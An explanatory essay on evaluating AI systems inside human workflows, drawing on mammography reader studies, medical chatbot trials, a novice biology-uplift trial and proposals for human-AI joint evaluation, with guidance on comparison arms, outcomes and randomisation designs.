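# Evaluating AI systems inside the workflows where people use them

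## What it means to evaluate an AI system inside a workflow

Most tests of AI systems give the system a fixed set of tasks and score its output. Such a test is a standalone evaluation if no person uses the output. A workflow evaluation, which some researchers call interaction-aware evaluation, measures what people and the AI system achieve together in the setting where they use it. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. For example, software that finds most of the tumours on a set of stored scans may help a radiologist, make no difference, or cause the radiologist to miss tumours they would have found without it. The methods for telling these cases apart come largely from medicine and from older research on automation in cockpits and control rooms.

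### One mammogram, from image to outcome

Breast screening is a useful example because researchers have studied nearly every step of it. A machine takes X-ray images of each breast from two angles. Detection software scores suspicious regions and marks those above a threshold. A radiologist looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and in standard double reading a second radiologist does the same. A woman who is recalled has further imaging, and perhaps a biopsy and treatment. If the radiologists missed a cancer, the diagnosis comes months or years later.

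For a standalone evaluation, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) advises manufacturers to measure the device "by itself, in the absence of any interaction with a clinician". They establish where the abnormalities are, from biopsies for example, then count how many the software marked and how often it marked healthy tissue. A companion document, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers what happens once a clinician sees the marks. Results can then change even if the algorithm stays the same. They may depend on whether the marks appear during the first look or only after it, on the size, outline and number of marks, and on what the clinician knows about the abnormalities the software can detect.

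Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a pilot experiment on this step in July 2026. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, gives the figures. Ten readers reviewed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The software caught 26 of the 40 cancers and correctly cleared 6 of the 20 healthy cases, so a standalone evaluation on this set would report a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 65% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) of 30%. Both are poor, but a set with many software errors is useful for studying how those errors affect readers. Without AI, the median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the software missed, or about ten. With AI, the median reader found 39%, or five to six, a drop that a standalone evaluation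 would not measure.

The study had only ten readers, and all of them read without AI first. On the 14 healthy cases where the software raised a false alarm, readers' specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. Chen and colleagues consider the readers' behaviour consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. But the readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain why they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software did mark would help to separate the two explanations.

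An earlier experiment makes automation bias the more likely explanation. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, used planted errors, which are mistakes that experimenters insert into AI output to see whether people catch them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard BI-RADS scale. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Correct and wrong suggestions came in the same set, so a change between rounds cannot explain the drop. However, the experimenters only pretended that the suggestions came from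 an AI product, and the error rate was high.

Unlike those two experiments, the Swedish MASAI trial followed patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious regions. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This shows that the AI workflow was not worse by more than the trial's preset margin of 20%, but it doesn't show that AI prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, specificity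 was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI.

These results are compatible with the Nottingham ones. The fall from 71% to 39% concerns only cancers that the software missed, and a programme can lose some of those and still benefit overall. The net effect depends partly on where the software is used in the workflow. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a reader study, describes three options: the software can replace one of two readers, sort examinations by expected risk, or advise the radiologist during the reading. Sorting has a side effect that no score for the algorithm measures. A radiologist who reads a batch with unusually many cancers may, without noticing, change how suspicious an examination must look before he or she recalls the patient.

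### The vocabulary

The examples below all concern mammogram reading, and the numbers in them are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One of the conditions that a study compares | Radiologists alone, software alone, or radiologists with software |
| Augmentation | The gain of people with AI over people alone | Readers find 74% of cancers alone and 77% with the software: 3 points |
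| Synergy | The gain of people with AI over the better of people alone and AI alone; negative when the combination does worse | The software alone finds 80%, so synergy in the same study is −3 points |
| Trust | A person's attitude towards the system, usually from a questionnaire | A reader rates the software 6 out of 7 for dependability |
| Reliance | What a person does with the system's advice | The reader recalls a woman because of a mark |
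| Trust calibration | The match between how far a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable it is, case by case | The reader double-checks the software on the kinds of tissue where it often fails |
| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | The reader clears a scan with a tumour because it has no mark |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | The reader dismisses a mark on a real tumour |
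| Withdrawal test | A measurement of what people can do without the AI after a period of use | After six months with the software, readers work through 50 scans without it |
| Deskilling | The loss of a skill that a person already had | Those readers now find fewer tumours unaided than they did before |
| Never-skilling | A learner's failure to acquire the skill at all | A trainee who has always had marks cannot find faint tumours alone |
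| Simulated user | A language model that plays the part of a human user in a test | The model poses as a patient who asks a chatbot about a scan result |
| Clustering | The similarity of cases that the same person or site handles, which lowers the information each case adds | A hundred readings by one cautious radiologist tell less than ten readings each by ten radiologists |
| Heterogeneity | Variation in true effects between studies, beyond what chance in sampling would produce | The software helps trainees in one study and does nothing for specialists in another |

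A study needs a software-only arm to distinguish augmentation, where people using AI outperform people alone, from synergy, where they outperform both people alone and the software alone. MASAI had no such arm, so its 6.7-point gain in sensitivity is augmentation, and whether there was also synergy is unknown. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) recommends reporting the gain over both baselines.

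### Attention, trust calibration and lasting competence

Long before radiologists had AI, industrial plants and aircraft had automatic control and people to monitor it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines the tasks designers leave to those people, usually monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Both are harder than they look. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical problem, because the company asks operators to judge the decisions of a computer it installed for deciding better than they do.

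In mammography, AI seems to draw readers' attention toward some lesions and away from others. The radiologists' society RSNA describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women. With AI, they were more accurate and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions. In the Nottingham experiment, readers looked less at the cancers that the software had missed, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second against 0.47 unaided. That change is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may well have looked at some of these tumours and dismissed them. AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers, 0.54 seconds against 0.56. But *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, attributes those two durations to false alarms instead, so they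 are weak evidence.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways that trust in automation can be poorly calibrated. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a system. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a detector that catches 90% of cancers and wrongly marks 5% of healthy women will mark about 5 women with cancer and 50 without. A reader who learns to ignore its marks is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a correct one.

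*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust alone does not determine reliance. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Lee also describes users who report low trust but follow the system's advice under time pressure. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities, and they give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

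Effects on lasting competence take the longest of the three to appear. Bainbridge argued that unused skills decay, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet people mostly take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. On this argument, the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because they give people the least practice. Her evidence came mainly from process control. How far it applies to reading scans or writing essays is an open empirical question that an experiment lasting one afternoon cannot answer.

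### How this differs from testing agents

Developers increasingly test AI systems as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and they often call such tests interactive. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting as interactive when the system deals with something outside itself, such as a tool, a website, a user or another agent, when its earlier behaviour helps determine the conditions it meets later, and when the evaluation has to account for that link. By this definition, a long conversation is not interactive if the tester wrote all the prompts in advance, but a short task with a single tool call may be if the result changes what follows.

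This definition doesn't require a person, and many of the benchmarks that satisfy it don't include one. WebArena tests agents on web pages, OSWorld tests them on an operating system, and τ-bench uses a simulated user. Xuan and colleagues themselves complain that developers underuse human validation and rely on automated checks or language models as judges, even when the claim is about what a user wanted.

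Interactive evaluation and workflow evaluation thus overlap only in part. An agent that changes a booking for a simulated customer is in an interactive setting, but no person is involved. The Nottingham experiment involved ten people, but the software processed the same 60 cases whatever the readers did, so on a strict reading its setting was not interactive. Testing a chatbot with a doctor who questions it about a patient, and rephrases after a poor answer, is both interactive and workflow evaluation. A good score on an agent benchmark may be strong evidence that the system can finish the task, but it does not directly measure attention, trust calibration or lasting competence in the people who will work with the system.

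### Who is in whose loop

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) object that "human in the loop", a phrase often used for any arrangement with a person in it, hides who is in control. For example, people may correct a video recommendation system when it shows something inappropriate, but the system treats the correction as one more input and still chooses what to show, so the human is in the AI's loop. In their other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, and the AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may answer that relieving acute pain matters more, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. Here the AI is in the human's loop, and the treatment would go ahead without the AI.

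For Natarajan and colleagues, how to evaluate a system depends on whether the AI or the person makes the decision. When the AI decides, they regard accuracy and similar measures as the usual standard. When the person decides, they want to measure the person's results and the wider goal, such as patients' health, and they call it essential to run ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes. The simplest ablation in a workflow is a study arm without the AI.

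As Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge, the line is less firm than the two examples suggest, because a narrow task such as spotting drug interactions can be part of a broad one such as diagnosis. MASAI contained both arrangements. The software determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan, and the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. Even where the AI is in charge, measuring its accuracy may not be enough. For example, Natarajan and colleagues would automate fraud detection, with software flagging suspicious transactions and people confirming them. Someone who confirms flags all day is in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator, and testing the software alone cannot show whether that person is still checking.

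## Deciding whether a standalone test is enough

A workflow evaluation needs people and time, so it makes sense to ask first whether a standalone test would answer the question. The clearest reason for caution about relying on standalone tests is a trial of medical chatbots, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). In the trial, 1,298 UK adults received short medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

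The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a different large language model to talk to, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

### From 95% to under 35%

Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved. Comparing the results with the conversations and with participants' final answers shows at which stage correct answers were lost.

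| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned somewhere in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Included in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

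About another 34 points were lost after a correct answer had already appeared on the screen. An average of 2.21 conditions came up in each conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from those the model had mentioned. The models' ranking when tested alone also didn't match their ranking in conversation. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation (though the margins of error overlap), yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

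People were better at naming a relevant condition without a chatbot, so a loss this large is hard to justify. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the three chatbot arms combined. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, just under half of the control group did. The arms did not differ significantly on the question of what to do, and about 43% of all answers to it were correct. A standalone test would already have raised doubts on this question, because the models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases.

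The usual standalone test of medical knowledge uses questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from one such benchmark, MedQA. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Results from simulated users did not predict the human results well either.

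The participants were not ill, and they were paid £2.25 to work from a written description. Someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The trial is strong evidence that a benchmark score can fail to predict what users achieve, but weaker evidence about how badly patients do today.

### Newer models and the first message

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but they leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. No one seems to have published a repeat of their design with newer models, though some later studies address parts of the problem.

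One possible remedy is for the chatbot to interview the user. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, and the other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. Each of these four was more accurate than the user-led version, judged against the diagnoses users reported receiving from a clinician, and listed the right diagnosis among its first five suggestions in about three quarters of cases. This suggests that a good part of the loss during the conversation is avoidable. But the accuracy figures don't measure the loss that follows, when users draw their own conclusions from the chatbot's list.

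Some people make good use of a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than the general public which findings to give the model and which suggestions to doubt.

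In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance, at the start of a conversation, between a patient's vague or misleading complaint and a problem that a clinician could work with. Exam questions begin with the problem already in workable form. In one of the paper's scripts, a patient writes that they are throwing up and might have food poisoning. The patient later discloses insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and abnormal breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

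In July 2026 they ran four such scripts on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 did. The instruction was less effective at getting models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, no model asked about chronic illness or medication without the instruction, and only one of the three did with it. The numbers are rough because each script ran once per model and condition, and Hua and colleagues point out that early advice is not always unsafe. Still, the problem that Bean and colleagues found in 2024 models had not disappeared by 2026.

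These scripted runs involved no patients, so they are a standalone evaluation, and they exposed a weakness that exam questions miss. *CARE-Bench* (2026) similarly tests how models respond to symptom messages that leave out important details. Part of the gap between benchmark scores and human results therefore comes from unrealistic inputs, and a better standalone test can close that part. But a standalone test can't measure whether a person in pain reads to the end of a long reply, or what they do afterwards.

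Standalone tests may also make a system look worse than it is in use. Hua and colleagues describe a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in which the system advised waiting 24 to 48 hours for an evaluation in more than half of the emergencies. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, objected that people typically use the product differently, because it is designed for follow-up questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives some support to this kind of objection, but the study had no human participants. Finding out whether follow-up questions make the product safe requires watching people answer them.

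### A laboratory trial about risk

Developers and governments also use evaluations to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked on biology tasks for eight weeks. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading language models of the time, which had scored well on biology benchmarks.

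The two arms did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completion of a core sequence of tasks. Very few people in either arm completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis suggested a modest benefit, although its range of uncertainty included no benefit.

To explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to a clearer advantage, Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Practical skill matters too, and participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

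Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, expect the opposite error. They argue that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse, because a malicious user contributes something too. Either error is possible, since a person may supply what the model lacks or fail to use what it offers. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person's expertise. A developer who sees a high score on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark may still be right to add safeguards immediately, because a trial takes months and a needless safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one. The developer would still not have measured how much the model helps.

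### Proposals for testing people and AI together

Several research groups want joint tests to become a normal part of AI evaluation, though for different reasons.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), start from economics. They argue that benchmarks without people steer developers towards replacing workers, and they propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. Such an evaluation specifies who takes part, what interface they use and how to score the result. The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses performance as a production function:

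Y = fᵢ(K, L)

In Y = fᵢ(K, L), Y is the performance of the person and model *i* together, K is the model's budget of computing or text, and L is minutes of human time. A standalone test measures fᵢ(K, 0), the performance with no human time, while fᵢ(0, L) is the performance of people working alone. The slope ∂fᵢ/∂L is the performance gained per extra minute of human time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model alone fixes 60% of bugs, ten minutes of a programmer's time raises this to 75%, and ten more minutes raise it to 77%. A company would probably want to pay for the first ten minutes but not the next ten, and it couldn't work that out from the standalone score of 60%.

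The Stanford group is still preparing its own evaluations, according to the project page. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, already compares people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case but focus more on the kind of AI that benchmarks encourage. They complain that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, when a good collaborator would also ask clarifying questions and admit uncertainty. This fits the medical examples, where a model can do well on exam questions without learning to interview patients. They would keep standalone tests as the first of three tiers, for fast and cheap screening. The second tier uses simulated users while developers refine a design, and the third uses real participants for systems close to deployment.

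In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) focus on harm that builds up over repeated use, such as emotional dependence on a companion chatbot. Every reply may pass a safety test even though the overall effect on the user is bad. They criticise current tests for measuring isolated replies, assuming that all users are alike, and measuring a model's capabilities rather than its effects on people. They propose designing scenarios around users' goals, measuring changes in beliefs and behaviour, and choosing between live participants, chat logs and simulations according to the question. In their view, involving people is not enough, because a study in which each person reacts to only one reply is still static.

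A writing assistant that doubles a student's output per hour would do well on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's production function, but Ibrahim and colleagues could consider it harmful if the student stopped trusting his or her own judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues also offer the most useful idea for avoiding repeated human studies. Once an experiment has established that a pattern in a model's replies affects people in a certain way, developers can test for that pattern without people.

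### Objections to joint tests

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a joint test may only measure how much people hold the AI back, and that if the AI is better alone, it should be tested alone and the person removed. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials with physicians. In one, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. Estimating how often this happens across fields requires pooled analyses.

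Sometimes an AI system does work better without a person, and a workflow evaluation with an AI-only arm is a good way to find out. But that arm has to represent a setup that could exist in practice. In the Oxford trial, the AI-only score of 94.9% depended on a complete scenario written by doctors, which a patient at home doesn't have. Software that reads X-rays avoids this problem because it receives the image directly. Even so, a hospital may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a radiologist in charge, and then patients' results will depend on how well the radiologist performs with the software. It is also often premature to blame the user when a person with the AI does worse than the AI alone. The fault may lie in an interface that shows its answer at the wrong moment, which a designer can fix.

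The decision also depends on time and money. The Oxford trial appeared about sixteen months after its last participant finished, and by then its models were old. Adam Mahdi, one of its senior authors, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a drug, may change every few weeks after its trial. Hua and colleagues' short instruction completely changed the models' opening behaviour, even though the models themselves stayed the same.

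The cost varies more than the objection suggests. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost the Oxford trial about £3,000, not counting platform fees and the work of doctors and researchers. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' paid time. Kulveit and colleagues hope to lower costs with shared platforms and simulated users, though they concede that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the diversity of real people. Findings about people may also stay valid longer than model scores. People will probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever model they use, but how much this matters depends on how well the model's questions draw those symptoms out.

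Finally, standalone tests are easier to repeat than studies with people, because participants differ in skill and motivation. Kulveit and colleagues single out experience with AI as an especially important difference that researchers still need to learn to measure. Careful design and larger samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. But a repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. Anyone can rerun the MedQA questions and get nearly the same score, yet that score would not have predicted how participants did. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports on a large review of benchmarks, which found scientific weaknesses in many tests of language models' capabilities and safety. Some of the variation between people is also worth measuring, because a buyer needs to know if a chatbot helps confident users but misleads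 hesitant ones.

### When to stop at a standalone test

A standalone test is enough if the result does not depend on what people put into the system or do with its output, or if no plausible finding about how people use the system would change the decision. The table applies this rule to some common purposes.

| Purpose of the test | Is a standalone test enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking software that processes stored files automatically, with no one reviewing the output | Yes | No person stands between the output and its use |
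| Checking whether a model produces illegal or toxic text | Yes | The claim is about the text itself |
| Narrowing twenty models down to three for further study | Usually | A mistake costs little, but the ranking may change once people use the models |
| Rejecting a model that fails even with complete information | Usually | Users rarely supply better information, although a weak tool can still help someone who checks it |
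| Checking a small update after a human study has linked the score to people's results | Yes, for a while | The link may break when the users, interface or task change |
| Deciding whether to add a safeguard against misuse | Often | Waiting for a trial may cost more than an unnecessary safeguard |
| Claiming that a chatbot helps patients decide what to do | No | Patients choose what to tell it and whether to follow it |
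| Claiming that a human reviewer will catch the system's errors | No | The claim is about the reviewer |
| Claiming that months of use do no harm | No | The harm may develop in the user while every single output looks fine |

Cheap tests can still come first for purposes in the lower part of the table. The developer of a symptom chatbot could start with complete cases, then try vague and misleading first messages, and fix whatever fails. Having a few dozen people think aloud while they use the chatbot would probably reveal the most obvious misunderstandings. A randomised trial makes sense once the system performs well on realistic inputs and the remaining doubt is about what people do with it, as long as the result could still stop or change the release.

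## Choosing the comparison, the outcomes and the sample size

A team planning a trial of people using an AI system should start by mapping the work, before it chooses a control group. The map lists each step, who does it, what information that person has, and who receives the result. In the case of a hospital alert, for example, software reads a patient's vital signs, a nurse sees a warning and calls a doctor, and the doctor examines the patient and may change the treatment. The team then marks which steps involve the AI and who acts on its output.

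Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain that the alert goes to a clinician, whose behaviour then affects the patient's outcome. If patients do no better with the alert, the warnings may be worthless, or they may be good but delivered in an unhelpful way. A team can tell which is true if it has recorded each step, such as whether the nurse opened the alert and whether the doctor came. Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture*, suggest writing down the objective of every task given to an AI, the constraint it should relieve, the inputs, and what would count as a usable result.

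The team should also decide in advance when people will see the AI's advice. If people answer first and see the advice afterwards, the team gets an unaided and an aided answer to every case. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it, so this design poorly represents a product that shows its advice immediately. The team should keep the same version of the model throughout, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, because an update partway through would change what the trial tests.

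### Three arms and a ceiling

Suppose a company has 1,000 yes-or-no cases with known right answers. People alone get 800 right, the AI alone gets 900, and people using the AI get 860.

- Augmentation = 86% − 80% = 6 points
- Synergy = 86% − 90% = −4 points

Without the AI-only arm, the company would see only the gain.

Lee adds another comparison, an imaginary referee who sees the person's first answer and the AI's answer to each case and always picks the right one if there is one. People are wrong on 20% of cases and the AI on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of cases, so the referee would get 980 of 1,000 cases right. People with the AI get 120 fewer right. Lee treats the referee's score as an upper bound that helps to diagnose failures, since no real referee knows the answers.

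Assuming that people and the AI make independent errors is probably too optimistic, because a hard case tends to be hard for both. The referee gets only 900 cases right if people also fail on all 100 that the AI gets wrong, and all 1,000 if their errors never coincide. A team that has both sets of answers should therefore count the cases that both got wrong. Even then, the team can't tell from the total of 860 how much over-reliance or under-reliance there was.

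The AI-only arm is often easy to run. Wang and Baiocchi describe running software silently, recording its recommendation for each case without showing it to anyone. This doesn't work for a chatbot, whose input depends on what a person types.

People in the human-only arm should normally work as they do now, with whatever tools they already have. Those tools may include AI that they use on their own, which complicates the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines* advises giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that the benefits of a better screen layout aren't credited to the algorithm. That is right for a researcher who wants to know what the algorithm contributes, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole product may care more about how it compares, layout included, with the system it has now.

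### Outcomes at the end of the work

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations, uses three kinds of outcome from the international standard on usability. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals, efficiency is the time and effort it takes, and satisfaction is how they feel about it. The paper's worked example, a study of a tool that suggests story angles to journalists, measured the number of angles worth pursuing, mental demand and perceived helpfulness. These are sensible measures of the tool, but they are all taken before anyone has reported or published a story.

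Measuring only an early step in a workflow can make an AI system look more useful than it is, because speeding up that step may only send more work to a slower one. Suppose a laboratory generates ten hypotheses a month and can test five. With AI it generates twenty but still tests five. A trial that counted only the hypotheses generated would show output doubling, even though the laboratory tested no more than before and its backlog grew by fifteen a month instead of five.

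Something like this may be happening in science. In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*, scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Hall (2026) gives more of the survey's results in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the 637 scientists, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which on a saving of seven hours is more than an hour and three quarters.

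These are scientists' own estimates, with no control group. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A longer backlog could be good if the new hypotheses are better than the old ones, but Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not look specifically at the quality of the hypotheses. The survey is a good reason to measure the later stages, but it can't show how much AI slowed them down or sped them up.

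For the hospital alert, a team could measure how quickly the nurse responds, how many extra tests the doctor orders, and how many patients deteriorate. Time spent checking the AI belongs in the AI arm's total time. Logs can help measure this checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of requests, for example to ask for a check or a revision. Logs miss checking outside the chat, such as repeating a measurement at the bench.

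Late outcomes are often rare, like the interval cancers in the MASAI trial, so measuring them takes a very large trial. A smaller trial may have to use an earlier outcome as its main one, but it can still measure how much work reaches the next step of the workflow.

### What to randomise

A trial can randomise cases, people, teams or whole sites. The table lists the usual designs.

| Design | How it works | What can distort the result |
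|---|---|---|
| Parallel, by case | Chance decides for each case whether the person sees the AI's advice | Habits that people form on assisted cases carry over to the others |
| Parallel, by person | Each person always has the AI or never has it | Colleagues in different arms influence one another |
| Crossover | Each person works for a period with the AI and for a period without it, in random order | Practice, remembered cases and new habits from the first period affect the second |
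| Cluster | Whole teams or sites have the AI or go without | Staff who know their site's arm may enrol different kinds of cases, and a few sites may differ by chance |
| Stepped wedge | Every site starts without the AI and receives it at a randomly chosen date | Other changes over time may look like effects of the AI |

Crossover trials need fewer people because each person serves as their own control. But the order of the conditions has to vary between people, which it did not in the Nottingham mammography experiment. The journalists in Ma and colleagues' example used the two tools in different orders, which balances out ordinary practice effects. Varying the order doesn't remove carry-over that is larger in one order than in the other, as when mammogram readers learn from the software where to look and then do better without it.

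Randomising cases has a similar weakness that is easier to overlook. Wang and Baiocchi calculate its size for several simple models of behaviour. In one, people agree with the AI more often the longer they have used it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the error in the estimated gain approaches

error = −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *b* is the rise in agreement that comes from full exposure. Take an AI that is right 90% of the time, as in the 1,000-case example, and a rise in agreement of 5 points. With the AI on every case, the habit would eventually add 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to people's accuracy. People who see advice on only half their cases form half the habit, which adds 2 points. If the true gain is 6 points, the trial will therefore report about 4.

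A trial can also overstate the gain. If people pay less attention to the AI each time it makes a mistake, those who see its advice on half the cases will see fewer mistakes, and so pay it more attention, than if they saw its advice on every case. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour of this kind.

Keeping each person in one arm throughout avoids the problem unless people affect one another, which they often do. Colleagues may pass on their opinion of the software, and if alerts send more patients to intensive care, the control group's patients compete for the same beds. In such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising groups or sites. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) makes the same recommendation for surgery, where a surgeon who works in both arms may carry lessons from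 the AI into operations without it.

A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital group that intends to install the system everywhere anyway. But by design, most of the AI cases come late and most of the comparison cases come early. If staffing improves over the same months, its effect will look like an effect of the AI in a simple before-and-after comparison. The analysis has to compare, within each month, sites that have the AI with sites that don't have it yet.

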